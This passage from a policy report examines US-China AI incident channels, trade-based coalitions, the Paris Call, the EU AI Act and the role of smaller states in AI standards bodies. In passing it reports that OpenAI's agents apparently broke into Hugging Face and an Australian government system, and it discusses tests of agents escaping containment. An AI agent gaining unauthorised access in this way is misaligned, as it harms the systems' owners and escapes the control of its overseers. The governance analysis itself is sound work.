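4. They tell the other government what the system did, whether it is still running, and that nobody ordered it.
5. The other government protects its own systems, asks questions, and holds off retaliating while it checks the account.
6. If the incident affects nuclear command systems or something equally critical, officials bring in both countries' leaders at once.

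Identifying whose AI carried out an attack can take days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had a week to draw its own conclusions before the US government had anything to tell it.

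A warning also has to be believable. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two can look the same to the country affected, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. To prove that an incident was an accident, the sender would have to share logs or other evidence, which might reveal what its most advanced systems can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

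A channel for reporting accidents might prevent a war, which would be a very large benefit, but it is not a safety standard, because it does not make accidents less likely or slow anyone down. A developer could release an untested model, cause an accident and report it promptly, and the channel would have worked as intended. The payoffs in the race models imply that anything that makes accidents less harmful can even weaken the incentive to hold back, although that effect is probably small compared with the danger of a mistaken retaliation.

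The governments would first need a notification threshold to make the channel part of a standard. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's test, since Hugging Face is an American company, but might have failed Chan's. The breach in Australia would have failed Triolo's test because it happened in neither country. A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor events and reveal more about each side's systems,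 while a high one would leave out the near misses from which regulators could learn most.

Major AI companies would also need a legal duty to report, which Triolo thinks both governments would have to impose before they could agree on a threshold. A voluntary accord would work less well because the company with the most embarrassing accident has the most reason to keep quiet. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators receive and judge the reports, but neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

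Only the last addition, common tests, would make it a safety standard. The exchange that Bessent described would let each country learn how the other examines its models, and could bring their methods closer together, but it would not oblige either country to act on a bad result. Under a standard, both would run the same tests before release, for example to see whether an agent can escape from a closed test environment, and would hold back any model that failed.

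### Why both powers may refuse limits

Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, any rule that slows American companies makes the country less safe. This makes agreement difficult, because even a perfectly verified limit would take away something Washington regards as protection. His remark in May suggests a similar difficulty. If the United States is talking because it is ahead, it has little reason to accept terms that would end its lead.

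China has its own reasons to resist common standards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the two countries agreed to cap computing power while the United States restricted chip sales, Chinese leaders would see the cap as a commitment to stay behind. American officials would think that a cap on capabilities only American models have reached gave China time to catch up. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

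The chip dispute makes agreement harder. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, the United States may see no need to accept limits on its own AI development in exchange for Chinese limits, because export controls already slow China without obliging the United States to do anything in return. If he is wrong, the controls will soon be less of a threat to China, which will then have less reason to bargain over them.

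American domestic politics adds an obstacle that would outlast Trump. Under the US constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Limits on AI have some public support. WGCU reported that voters from both parties opposed unrestrained data-centre growth in the November midterm elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But people who want their own government to restrain AI companies may not want it to share test results with China, especially during a political row over chip exports.

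### Why they may accept narrow rules

These objections are much weaker against rules that don't affect either side's position in the race than against rules that would slow development or reveal how the best models work. An AI agent that escapes its test environment could disable a hospital in Chicago or Shanghai, regardless of which country's company built it. Criminals could use an American model against Chinese banks, or a Chinese model against American banks. Neither government would gain from such events, and each would probably want to hear about them early.

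Their behaviour in 2026 gives this argument some support. They agreed on the channel in September despite their disputes over chips, and in November Trump promised joint guardrails within days of tightening chip restrictions. McGuire expects little from the talks but still thinks they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees those risks and what each can do within its own system. That goal is modest, but the race models suggest that a shared view of the danger may have to come before any limit.

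The reported understanding on military AI shows that even a narrow agreement can be unclear. Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover only the start of a large strike. VOA reported that neither government put the understanding in a written statement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved hundreds of these recommendations an hour would still technically meet a requirement for human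 involvement.

Bessent insists that the principle has "nothing to do with competition". But Liao says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries, which gives reason to doubt this. A human check can slow those decisions, and each side would worry that the other had quietly removed it. The understanding may still help commanders who want a reason to keep people in charge, but rivals could hardly verify compliance, so it is an unlikely model for a binding standard.

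Rules against misuse by outsiders pose a different problem because they would burden the two countries unequally. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Open-weight models are so hard to safeguard that a strict test of resistance to misuse would heavily burden this strategy, which gives China influence abroad. Conditions on models that companies use internally would probably burden the United States more, because its developers are further ahead. A workable bargain might combine both kinds of rules, although each government would then give up something it values.

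### Which standards fall within the overlap

| Possible standard | American position | Chinese position | Within the overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of serious AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed in September 2026 | Yes, once they define an incident |
| Legal duty on companies to report incidents at home | Has relied on voluntary promises | No public commitment to the United States | Possibly, through each country's own law |
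| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | Wants closer coordination on safety risks | Probably |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Publicly supports human control in general | In principle, with no means of checking |
| Common pass marks that can stop a release | Opposes "globalist regulation" | Has not publicly proposed any to Washington | Not at present |
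| Limits on computing power or the pace of development | Wants to keep its lead | Close enough to hope to catch up | No |
| An international body with authority over AI | Rejects it | Has proposed a world AI organisation | No |

The entries in the last column are judgements, and those in the middle of the table could change. If the two governments define an incident and require companies to report it, they will need technical staff who speak to each other regularly. Those staff could later compare tests, first on past accidents and then on unreleased models. A serious accident that harmed both countries might speed this up, or it might end the talks if one side refused to believe the other's explanation.

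Almost everything the United States and China might both accept would make a race less dangerous without slowing it. These measures also concern only the two countries. Trump's phrase "the two of us" describes the kind of agreement his administration seems most willing to make. A warning channel based on such an agreement would not alert Australia, even though an American company's agent had entered an Australian government system.

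## How a coalition could press those who stay outside

Other countries buy much of what American and Chinese AI companies sell, and a few make parts essential to every advanced chip. Although they cannot outvote the United States and China, a coalition of them could use this trade to make it expensive to stay outside a common standard.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would audit countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's laws meet an agreed minimum standard and whether its regulator can enforce them. In one version, national law would require licences for training and releasing a frontier model that takes more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, for the company that trains it, and for any data centre with more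 than about 1,000 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training above the same number of operations, but this version would allow it with a licence.

Working through governments protects secrets. An American regulator would inspect American companies and a Chinese regulator Chinese ones, so international staff would not need to see anyone's training code. But each country would have to rely on its rival's regulator. An auditor can read a licensing law and interview the officials who apply it, but would struggle to find out whether they ignored a favoured company's failed test.

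Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods made with such AI, and could also stop selling those countries chips and models. In a stricter version, a country has to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually costs the punisher money, so each government hopes that another will do it, but under the stricter version a government that keeps trading with an outsider risks losing its own certificate.

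Imagine a country with one AI company, 5,000 H100 chips and no licensing law:

1. The auditors find that anyone there may train a frontier model without asking, and they refuse the certificate.
2. Chip sellers in certified countries stop deliveries. The company keeps its existing chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, so at first it carries on as before. It falls behind later, when its competitors buy better chips.
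3. Certified countries ban the company's model and the goods that other firms have made with its help. A furniture exporter that used the model to design chairs loses its foreign customers and complains to the government.
4. The government passes a licensing law. If it cannot afford a technical agency, it asks the international organisation to monitor the company on its behalf and keeps the power to impose penalties.
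5. The auditors return and grant the certificate. Under the stricter version, the country must now restrict its own trade with uncertified countries, even if one of them is its neighbour and main customer.

The third step would be the hardest to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a chair. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control methods would have to change. A ban limited to models and the services that run on them would be easier to enforce, but it would give the furniture exporter no reason to complain.

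The scheme also depends on which countries are members. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow one after another. If the organisation refused the United States a certificate, every member would have to give up either American AI or its own certificate, and many would probably give up the certificate.

Supporters of linking a safety treaty to trade cite Hoffman and colleagues' *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). The main exceptions were treaties about trade and finance. But countries usually join a trade treaty because they want the trade, while members of a safety treaty enforced through trade would have to give some of it up. Schemes that use exclusion to enforce safety or good conduct are closer precedents.

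### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports. Each country then decides which foreign airlines to let in. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar airlines from those that don't. After it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico took 28 months to regain its earlier rating.

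Countries also help others that fail audits. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until they had resolved a serious safety concern.

Trager and colleagues report that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Even a thousandfold rise would mean that accidents per passenger fell by a factor of about 1,800. Most of that improvement must have come from better aircraft, navigation and training, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much the threat of exclusion contributed.

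The threat works in aviation because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and the government there can see it and refuse to let it land. Refusing also protects that government's own citizens, so it doesn't depend on solidarity with other countries. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh to protect British tourists after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai.

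AI resembles aviation only in part. A hospital's contract for a diagnostic model is visible, and a health ministry that bans an unsafe model protects its patients from bad diagnoses. But a criminal abroad can still use the banned model to attack the hospital. Another difference is that the great powers have similar interests in safe flying, while Trager and colleagues expect those powers' interests in AI regulation to diverge.

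### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors judge a country's laws and use 11 outcomes to measure how well they work in practice. Countries that have serious weaknesses but promise to fix them go on a "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list".

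Only the black list comes with a call for countermeasures, but the grey list can also harm a country's economy. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and these are difficult to separate from the effect of listing, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

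Compliance with the recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The rise is therefore better evidence that governments changed their laws and institutions than that criminals laundered less money.

Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that handles money from a listed country has to make extra checks and may face heavy fines if it misses something, so it charges more or turns the customer away. An AI certificate could work in a similar way. Without an order from its government, an insurer might refuse to cover a hospital that uses an uncertified model, or a cloud company might refuse to host the model.

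But the FATF's pressure relies heavily on the dollar, because a bank that loses access to dollar payments can hardly do international business. The United States belongs to the FATF and has punished foreign banks severely. The closest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and large cloud services, and American companies dominate both. A coalition without the United States would therefore lack the kind of threat that makes banks so careful. The grey list has also mostly included small and medium-sized economies, so its record is good evidence that exclusion can influence a country like Kenya, but not that it could influence a superpower.

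### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators. Its members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members later had to restrict exports to non-members and trade with them in products that contained the chemicals. A country that had not joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty anyway.

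Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for help of this kind. Every UN member state had joined by 2009, and the world has now phased out about 98% of the controlled chemicals compared with 1990.

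Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs. Staying out meant losing trade, joining brought money, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Nobody can say exactly how much each of these three factors contributed. The United States, home to the largest CFC producer, also wanted the treaty.

To protect early members from having to act alone, the negotiators had agreed that the treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. An AI agreement could copy this rule. If the threshold were two-thirds of the world's compute, a coalition without the United States could not meet it, because the United States alone has about 75%. If it were two-thirds of economic output, all countries other than the United States and China would together fall short, with about 57% on IMF figures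 for 2024.

The comparison is also weak because a banned AI model may be harder to replace than a banned coolant. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a government that bans the most capable model may leave its companies with a worse one. A ban does these companies the least harm when certified models are nearly as good as the banned ones. A coalition therefore has more power over the second-best developer, whose product buyers can easily replace, than over the leader.

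### The Paris Call

Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups also signed. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) takes its full list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office.

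More governments attended the meeting than signed. The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews (2026). The United States and China did not sign, and BetaKit reported that Google and Meta had not either.

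The signatories want evaluations to concentrate on loss of control and on malicious use, especially in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The commitments that ABC Color describes would need more detail before an outsider could check them:

| Commitment | Who has to act | What a checkable version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the public about models' capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | A fixed list of what to disclose, and when |
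| Help qualified independent experts evaluate models | Developers | Rules on access, and on what follows a bad result |
| Have a way to interrupt a model's operation | Developers | A test that the shutdown works |
| Publish non-sensitive results in a common format and a public repository | Governments, developers and researchers | An agreed meaning of "non-sensitive" |
| Give early warning of serious incidents | Governments and developers | A threshold and a deadline |
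| Open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Legal protection in each country |
| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | New laws or a treaty |

The French presidency's communiqué has neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to Libnanews. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

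The Call also puts almost no pressure on those who stay outside. Google can sell the same products in Canada as before, and it avoids the work of publishing results in a common format. The public repository might change this a little. If a Dutch ministry could compare test results for four models and found none for a fifth, it would have a reason to leave the fifth out of its tender. But the ministry would have to count missing results against a product, which no signatory has promised to do.

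### Access to a market as a lever

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements. These would include compulsory testing before release and independent audits. The countries would share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and prepare common red lines for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

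Together these economies produce somewhat more than a quarter of the world's output. How much that could restrain developers depends on how they write the rule. Suppose that a model sells for 12 months before a better one replaces it, that its developer makes a quarter of its profit in the coalition, and that the standard requires two months of testing. If the rule covers only sales inside the coalition, the developer can release the model elsewhere at once and lose only two months of coalition sales, or about 4% of its profit. Waiting everywhere would cost it about 17%, so it releases elsewhere first and the race continues.

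The coalition could instead refuse any model that its developer released anywhere before the model passed. A developer that defied this rule would lose the whole 25% of its profit, so it would do better to wait. In this simple case, the longest delay the coalition can obtain, as a share of the model's commercial life, equals the coalition's share of the developer's profit. If that life is one year, a quarter of the profit allows a delay of up to three months. However, the calculation leaves out the race itself. A developer convinced that three months would decide who reaches superintelligence first might give up far more than a quarter of its profit.

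EU rules have had mixed success in changing what companies do elsewhere. Trager and colleagues describe how Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy, and how the EU's data protection law influenced companies' policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. But in 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, and Apple launched its AI features there months later than in the United States. A company saves money by using one privacy system everywhere, but it loses money in every market where it holds back a finished product. Market pressure is therefore more likely to spread tests, records and audits around the world than to spread delays in releasing products.

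### The EU's powers

The EU is the only large market that already has powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, wherever they are based. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

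It is too early to judge the EU by its fines. Under the Digital Markets Act, another EU digital law, the Commission took 13 months from opening its first investigations to fining Apple and Meta in April 2025. A frontier model may be out of date before a case that long ends, so the power to restrict a model matters more than the power to fine its provider. Restricting a model is harder, though, because European businesses that had built their services on it would lose access too.

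A withdrawal would apply only in the EU. It would have a wider effect only if other governments treated a European finding as a reason to act themselves, as aviation authorities can when one country halts flights. LaForge and Orr's shared testing facilities could make this easier, because a government is more likely to trust a finding that its own experts helped produce.

### Models and users beyond the coalition's reach

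A coalition has no sales to block when a developer uses a model only inside its own company. It could require any company selling in its market to submit internal models for testing too, but it would first have to know those models existed. Cutting off chips would affect internal use directly, though only a country that controls the supply can do that.

A coalition would have even less leverage over armies. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI because they expect progress on governing military AI to be slower and more difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security also recur in national laws across the countries it covers, and calls the one in the EU's AI Act the clearest. Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell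 whether a rule exists. A developer shut out of civilian markets for failing a safety test could still sell the same model to its own country's armed forces, and those contracts might make up for some of the lost sales.

The threat of losing access to a coalition's market is weaker against developers of open-weight models. A coalition can forbid banks and hospitals to use an uncertified model, and most would obey, but it cannot stop people from downloading the file. A developer that gives its model away also has few direct sales to lose. It may still care about customers who pay it to host the model, which gives a coalition some influence before the model is published, but a later withdrawal order cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

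### Dependence and retaliation

A coalition that threatens to stop buying American AI has to be able to manage without it. The June directive that kept foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models showed that Washington can also threaten to cut off access. At that month's G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger of frontier models but criticised the directive as nationalist, according to SecurityWeek. An American ban could deprive European companies of tools they use every day, and that might well hurt them sooner than losing European customers would hurt American companies.

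Some coalition members have supplies that American companies need. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, is home to the chipmaking-equipment company ASML, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory in AI chips. By withholding supplies, these countries could slow every frontier developer, including those that use their models only internally. But the US government has a say over the sale of ASML's machines because they contain American parts, and South Korea relies on the United States for its defence, so both countries have a lot to lose from a dispute.

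The United States has already used trade to fight digital rules it dislikes. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. In August 2025, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A safety standard that kept an American model out of Europe could easily provoke the same response.

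International law offers only modest protection. Trager and colleagues argue that trade agreements allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as governments do not discriminate arbitrarily. They add that a rule based on an international standard is easier to defend than one a country wrote itself. However, the World Trade Organization's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so even a country with a good case could wait years for redress.

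Retaliation would be hardest on small countries acting alone. Coalition members could agree in advance to respond together to a tariff on any one of them, and to compensate the member that suffers most. The coalition could also start by requiring testing and audits, which American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted in principle, and ban only developers that refuse both. The US government would find it harder to call such a rule an attack on American technology if several American companies had already complied with it.

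## How smaller states take part in writing the standards

A small country that helps to enforce a standard will want a say in what it requires. It may be invited to meetings, where its delegate can listen and speak, or get a vote on whether to accept a text that others have drafted, but neither changes the text by itself. To change it, the country needs someone who proposes exact wording, defends it in the drafting group and keeps attending until the wording is in the published version.

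Suppose Kenya wants a standard on safeguards to require tests in every main language of the countries where a developer sells its model. An invited delegate can give a speech about Kiswahili. A delegate with a vote can also vote against a draft that requires tests only in English, but defeating that draft would not create a rule about Kiswahili. A Kenyan expert in the drafting group can write the clause and show the group test results in which safeguards failed in Kiswahili.

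In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted the members of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. Bizimungu, in *Is there risk AI policies might become symbolic in Africa*, cites the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for the same number, but says these countries have joined no global AI governance discussions at all. That is an overstatement, because the count excluded the UN's own forums, where these countries have seats.

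### One country, one vote

The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, are countries, and each national standards body has one vote, according to a presentation by the committee. Participating members must vote on drafts and contribute to the work. Observing members receive the documents and may comment, but cannot vote on the committee's internal decisions.

Membership has grown quickly. ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 and 26, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which puts the share of developing countries at about a third. A slightly older list of 41 participating members gives the following picture by region and income:

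| Region | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle or low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Americas | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Africa has more than a quarter of the world's countries but only five of these 41 members (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe). Ecuador is the only member from Latin America.

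In principle, the poorer members have considerable voting power. A draft international standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative. If all 75 members voted and no one else did, 19 negative votes would be enough, and about 25 of the members are developing countries. But they would have to agree with each other, which is hard for a group as varied as China, India and Rwanda. ISO and IEC also disregard negative votes submitted without technical reasons, so a country needs an expert to cast one that counts.

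Drafters have usually settled most of the text by the time of the ballot. A project starts when enough participating members support it and at least five promise experts. Those experts write the drafts in a working group, with one of them as editor. National bodies then send comments, each giving the clause, the objection and the proposed new wording, and the group goes through them. A country without an expert can still send a comment, but nobody will be there to defend it. Open disagreement in the full committee is uncommon enough that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records all 34 resolutions as unanimous unless otherwise noted.

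### Who holds the pen

A convenor runs each working group, sets its agenda and judges when it has reached agreement. The business plan lists 15 convenor posts, counting the joint groups that SC 42 runs with other committees. People from high-income countries hold 13 of them, and the other two convenors come from China and South Africa. The South African convenor represents a partner committee on language.

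Wealth explains this pattern better than AI leadership does. Ireland has three of the posts, the United States two and China one. Irish convenors lead the group on foundational standards, which produced the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the group on trustworthiness. This shows that a country without a frontier developer can take a leading part in the drafting. It doesn't prove Irish national influence, because convenors are supposed to be neutral and several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

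The editors' nationalities show a similar pattern. In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for 11 projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Four editors were British, two were German, two were French, and India, Japan and China had one each.

The experts' employers or governments pay them, not ISO or IEC. This favours large companies and countries that see standards as industrial policy. China set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Chinese state institute brought together more than 30 leaders and experts from research institutes and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba to discuss international AI standards.

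India has struggled to keep its experts involved without that kind of backing. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* has the note "No further response" for some people who had said they would contribute to particular standards. Another expert, from the IT company TCS, had asked to leave the group. India has one of the world's largest software industries, so a country like Uganda will find it even harder to keep people involved in a project for three years. SC 42 had 61 active projects in 2025, far more than two or three volunteers could follow.

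Travel adds to the cost. Up to 2025, SC 42 had held nine plenary meetings with a physical venue, in Asia, Europe and the United States but never in Africa or Latin America. About half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary now join online, which helps with the cost. Attendance can still be irregular at its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed Zimbabwe among the participating members for the November 2025 meeting in Chengdu. Zimbabwe was not on the list for São Paulo six months later, where the only African members were Nigeria and South Africa (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

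Some organisations influence the committee's work without having a vote. The OECD is a liaison body, so it can see drafts, comment and send experts, and it proposed a project that the committee adopted. ISO also lists the European Commission, UNESCO and the World Trade Organization as liaisons, but not the African Union. Africa has few voting members, and a liaison seat backed by two or three good experts might achieve more for it than a dozen new memberships without experts.

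### The institutes' network and the UN

The international network of AI safety institutes is much smaller. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and there were none from Latin America. The members adopt no binding texts, so votes matter little. Those who run the tests and write up the methods have the most influence, so a country gains little from membership unless it can do that work.

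UN bodies are open to far more countries, but they do not write standards. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, count the resolution among the steps the UN is taking to build a global framework. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. They include the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, according to ITU (2026), and several Africans, including Joyce Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda. Nabende told AI4D, an African research network, that she wanted to bring scientific evidence from the global South.

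The panel's task is to assess evidence each year without prescribing policy, so its influence on standards is indirect. But if it found that safeguards failed more often in African languages, a Kenyan expert on a drafting committee would have a much stronger case for the Kiswahili clause.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. All UN members can take part, along with companies and researchers, but its mandate calls for the co-chairs to write a summary rather than for a binding decision. Two months later, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' Call asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, which suggests that the Dialogue had not filled that role.

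Open meetings also don't guarantee balanced attendance. ITU's *AI for Good* (2026) reports that people from at least 169 countries attended the agency's own 2025 AI summit, also in Geneva, but 79% of participants were from developed countries and only 21% from developing ones. Counting only the number of countries represented would have made attendance look more balanced than it was.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

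China has built a separate body whose members are mostly countries missing from Western-led initiatives. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

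Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all 29 signatories. Supercar Blondie is a lifestyle site, but its list includes every signatory that Xinhua names. Ten of the countries are African, and none belongs to the G7 or the EU. By a rough count, 20 of the 29 were among the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives in 2024. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the agreement and also endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' Call, so smaller states are not simply choosing sides.

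By November, China's foreign ministry was citing 38 founding members and said the country's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays ministry briefings. The ministry said China was taking the lead in ratification and would now work to get the organisation running. WAICO therefore had a signed agreement but was not yet fully operating.

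At the Shanghai conference where Xi Jinping announced the organisation, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO offers seats, but its members' influence will depend on its voting rules, who staffs its technical groups and who funds it. If China supplies most of the money and experts, Lesotho could have a vote but still receive finished drafts from a larger country. Practical cooperation and training, which the ministry named as priorities, may help Lesotho more than the vote.

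### What Singapore did

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, but it has taken on work that other countries need. It is a participating member of SC 42, according to *Participation in international standardisation* from IMDA, its media and technology regulator. It also ran the main tests in the institutes' second joint exercise. The country that runs these tests chooses the software, prepares the prompts and writes much of the first report, and its partners then comment on decisions it has already made.

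Singapore has also played a role as host. The *Singapore Consensus* took its name from a meeting there, and in February 2024 ASEAN's digital ministers met in Singapore and adopted a regional guide to AI governance that closely follows Singapore's own framework. That November, Singapore signed an AI safety agreement with Britain, one of several bilateral deals listed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has also matched its testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001 requirement by requirement, so a company that has completed Singapore's checks can see which parts of the international standard it has already covered.

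Singapore has influenced how AI models are tested, but this does not let it decide when OpenAI or Alibaba may release one. Its influence required a government laboratory, skilled staff and years of continuous work. Singapore's income per head is among the highest in the world. Its example therefore shows that a small population is no obstacle, but gives much less reason to think that a poor country could do the same.

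### What African governments asked for and got

For years, African governments have asked to help draft the standards. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that the African Union demanded in a 2022 declaration that Africans set out their own AI ethics, policies and accountability frameworks, and that in 2024 it called for global mechanisms to reflect the perspectives of the global South.

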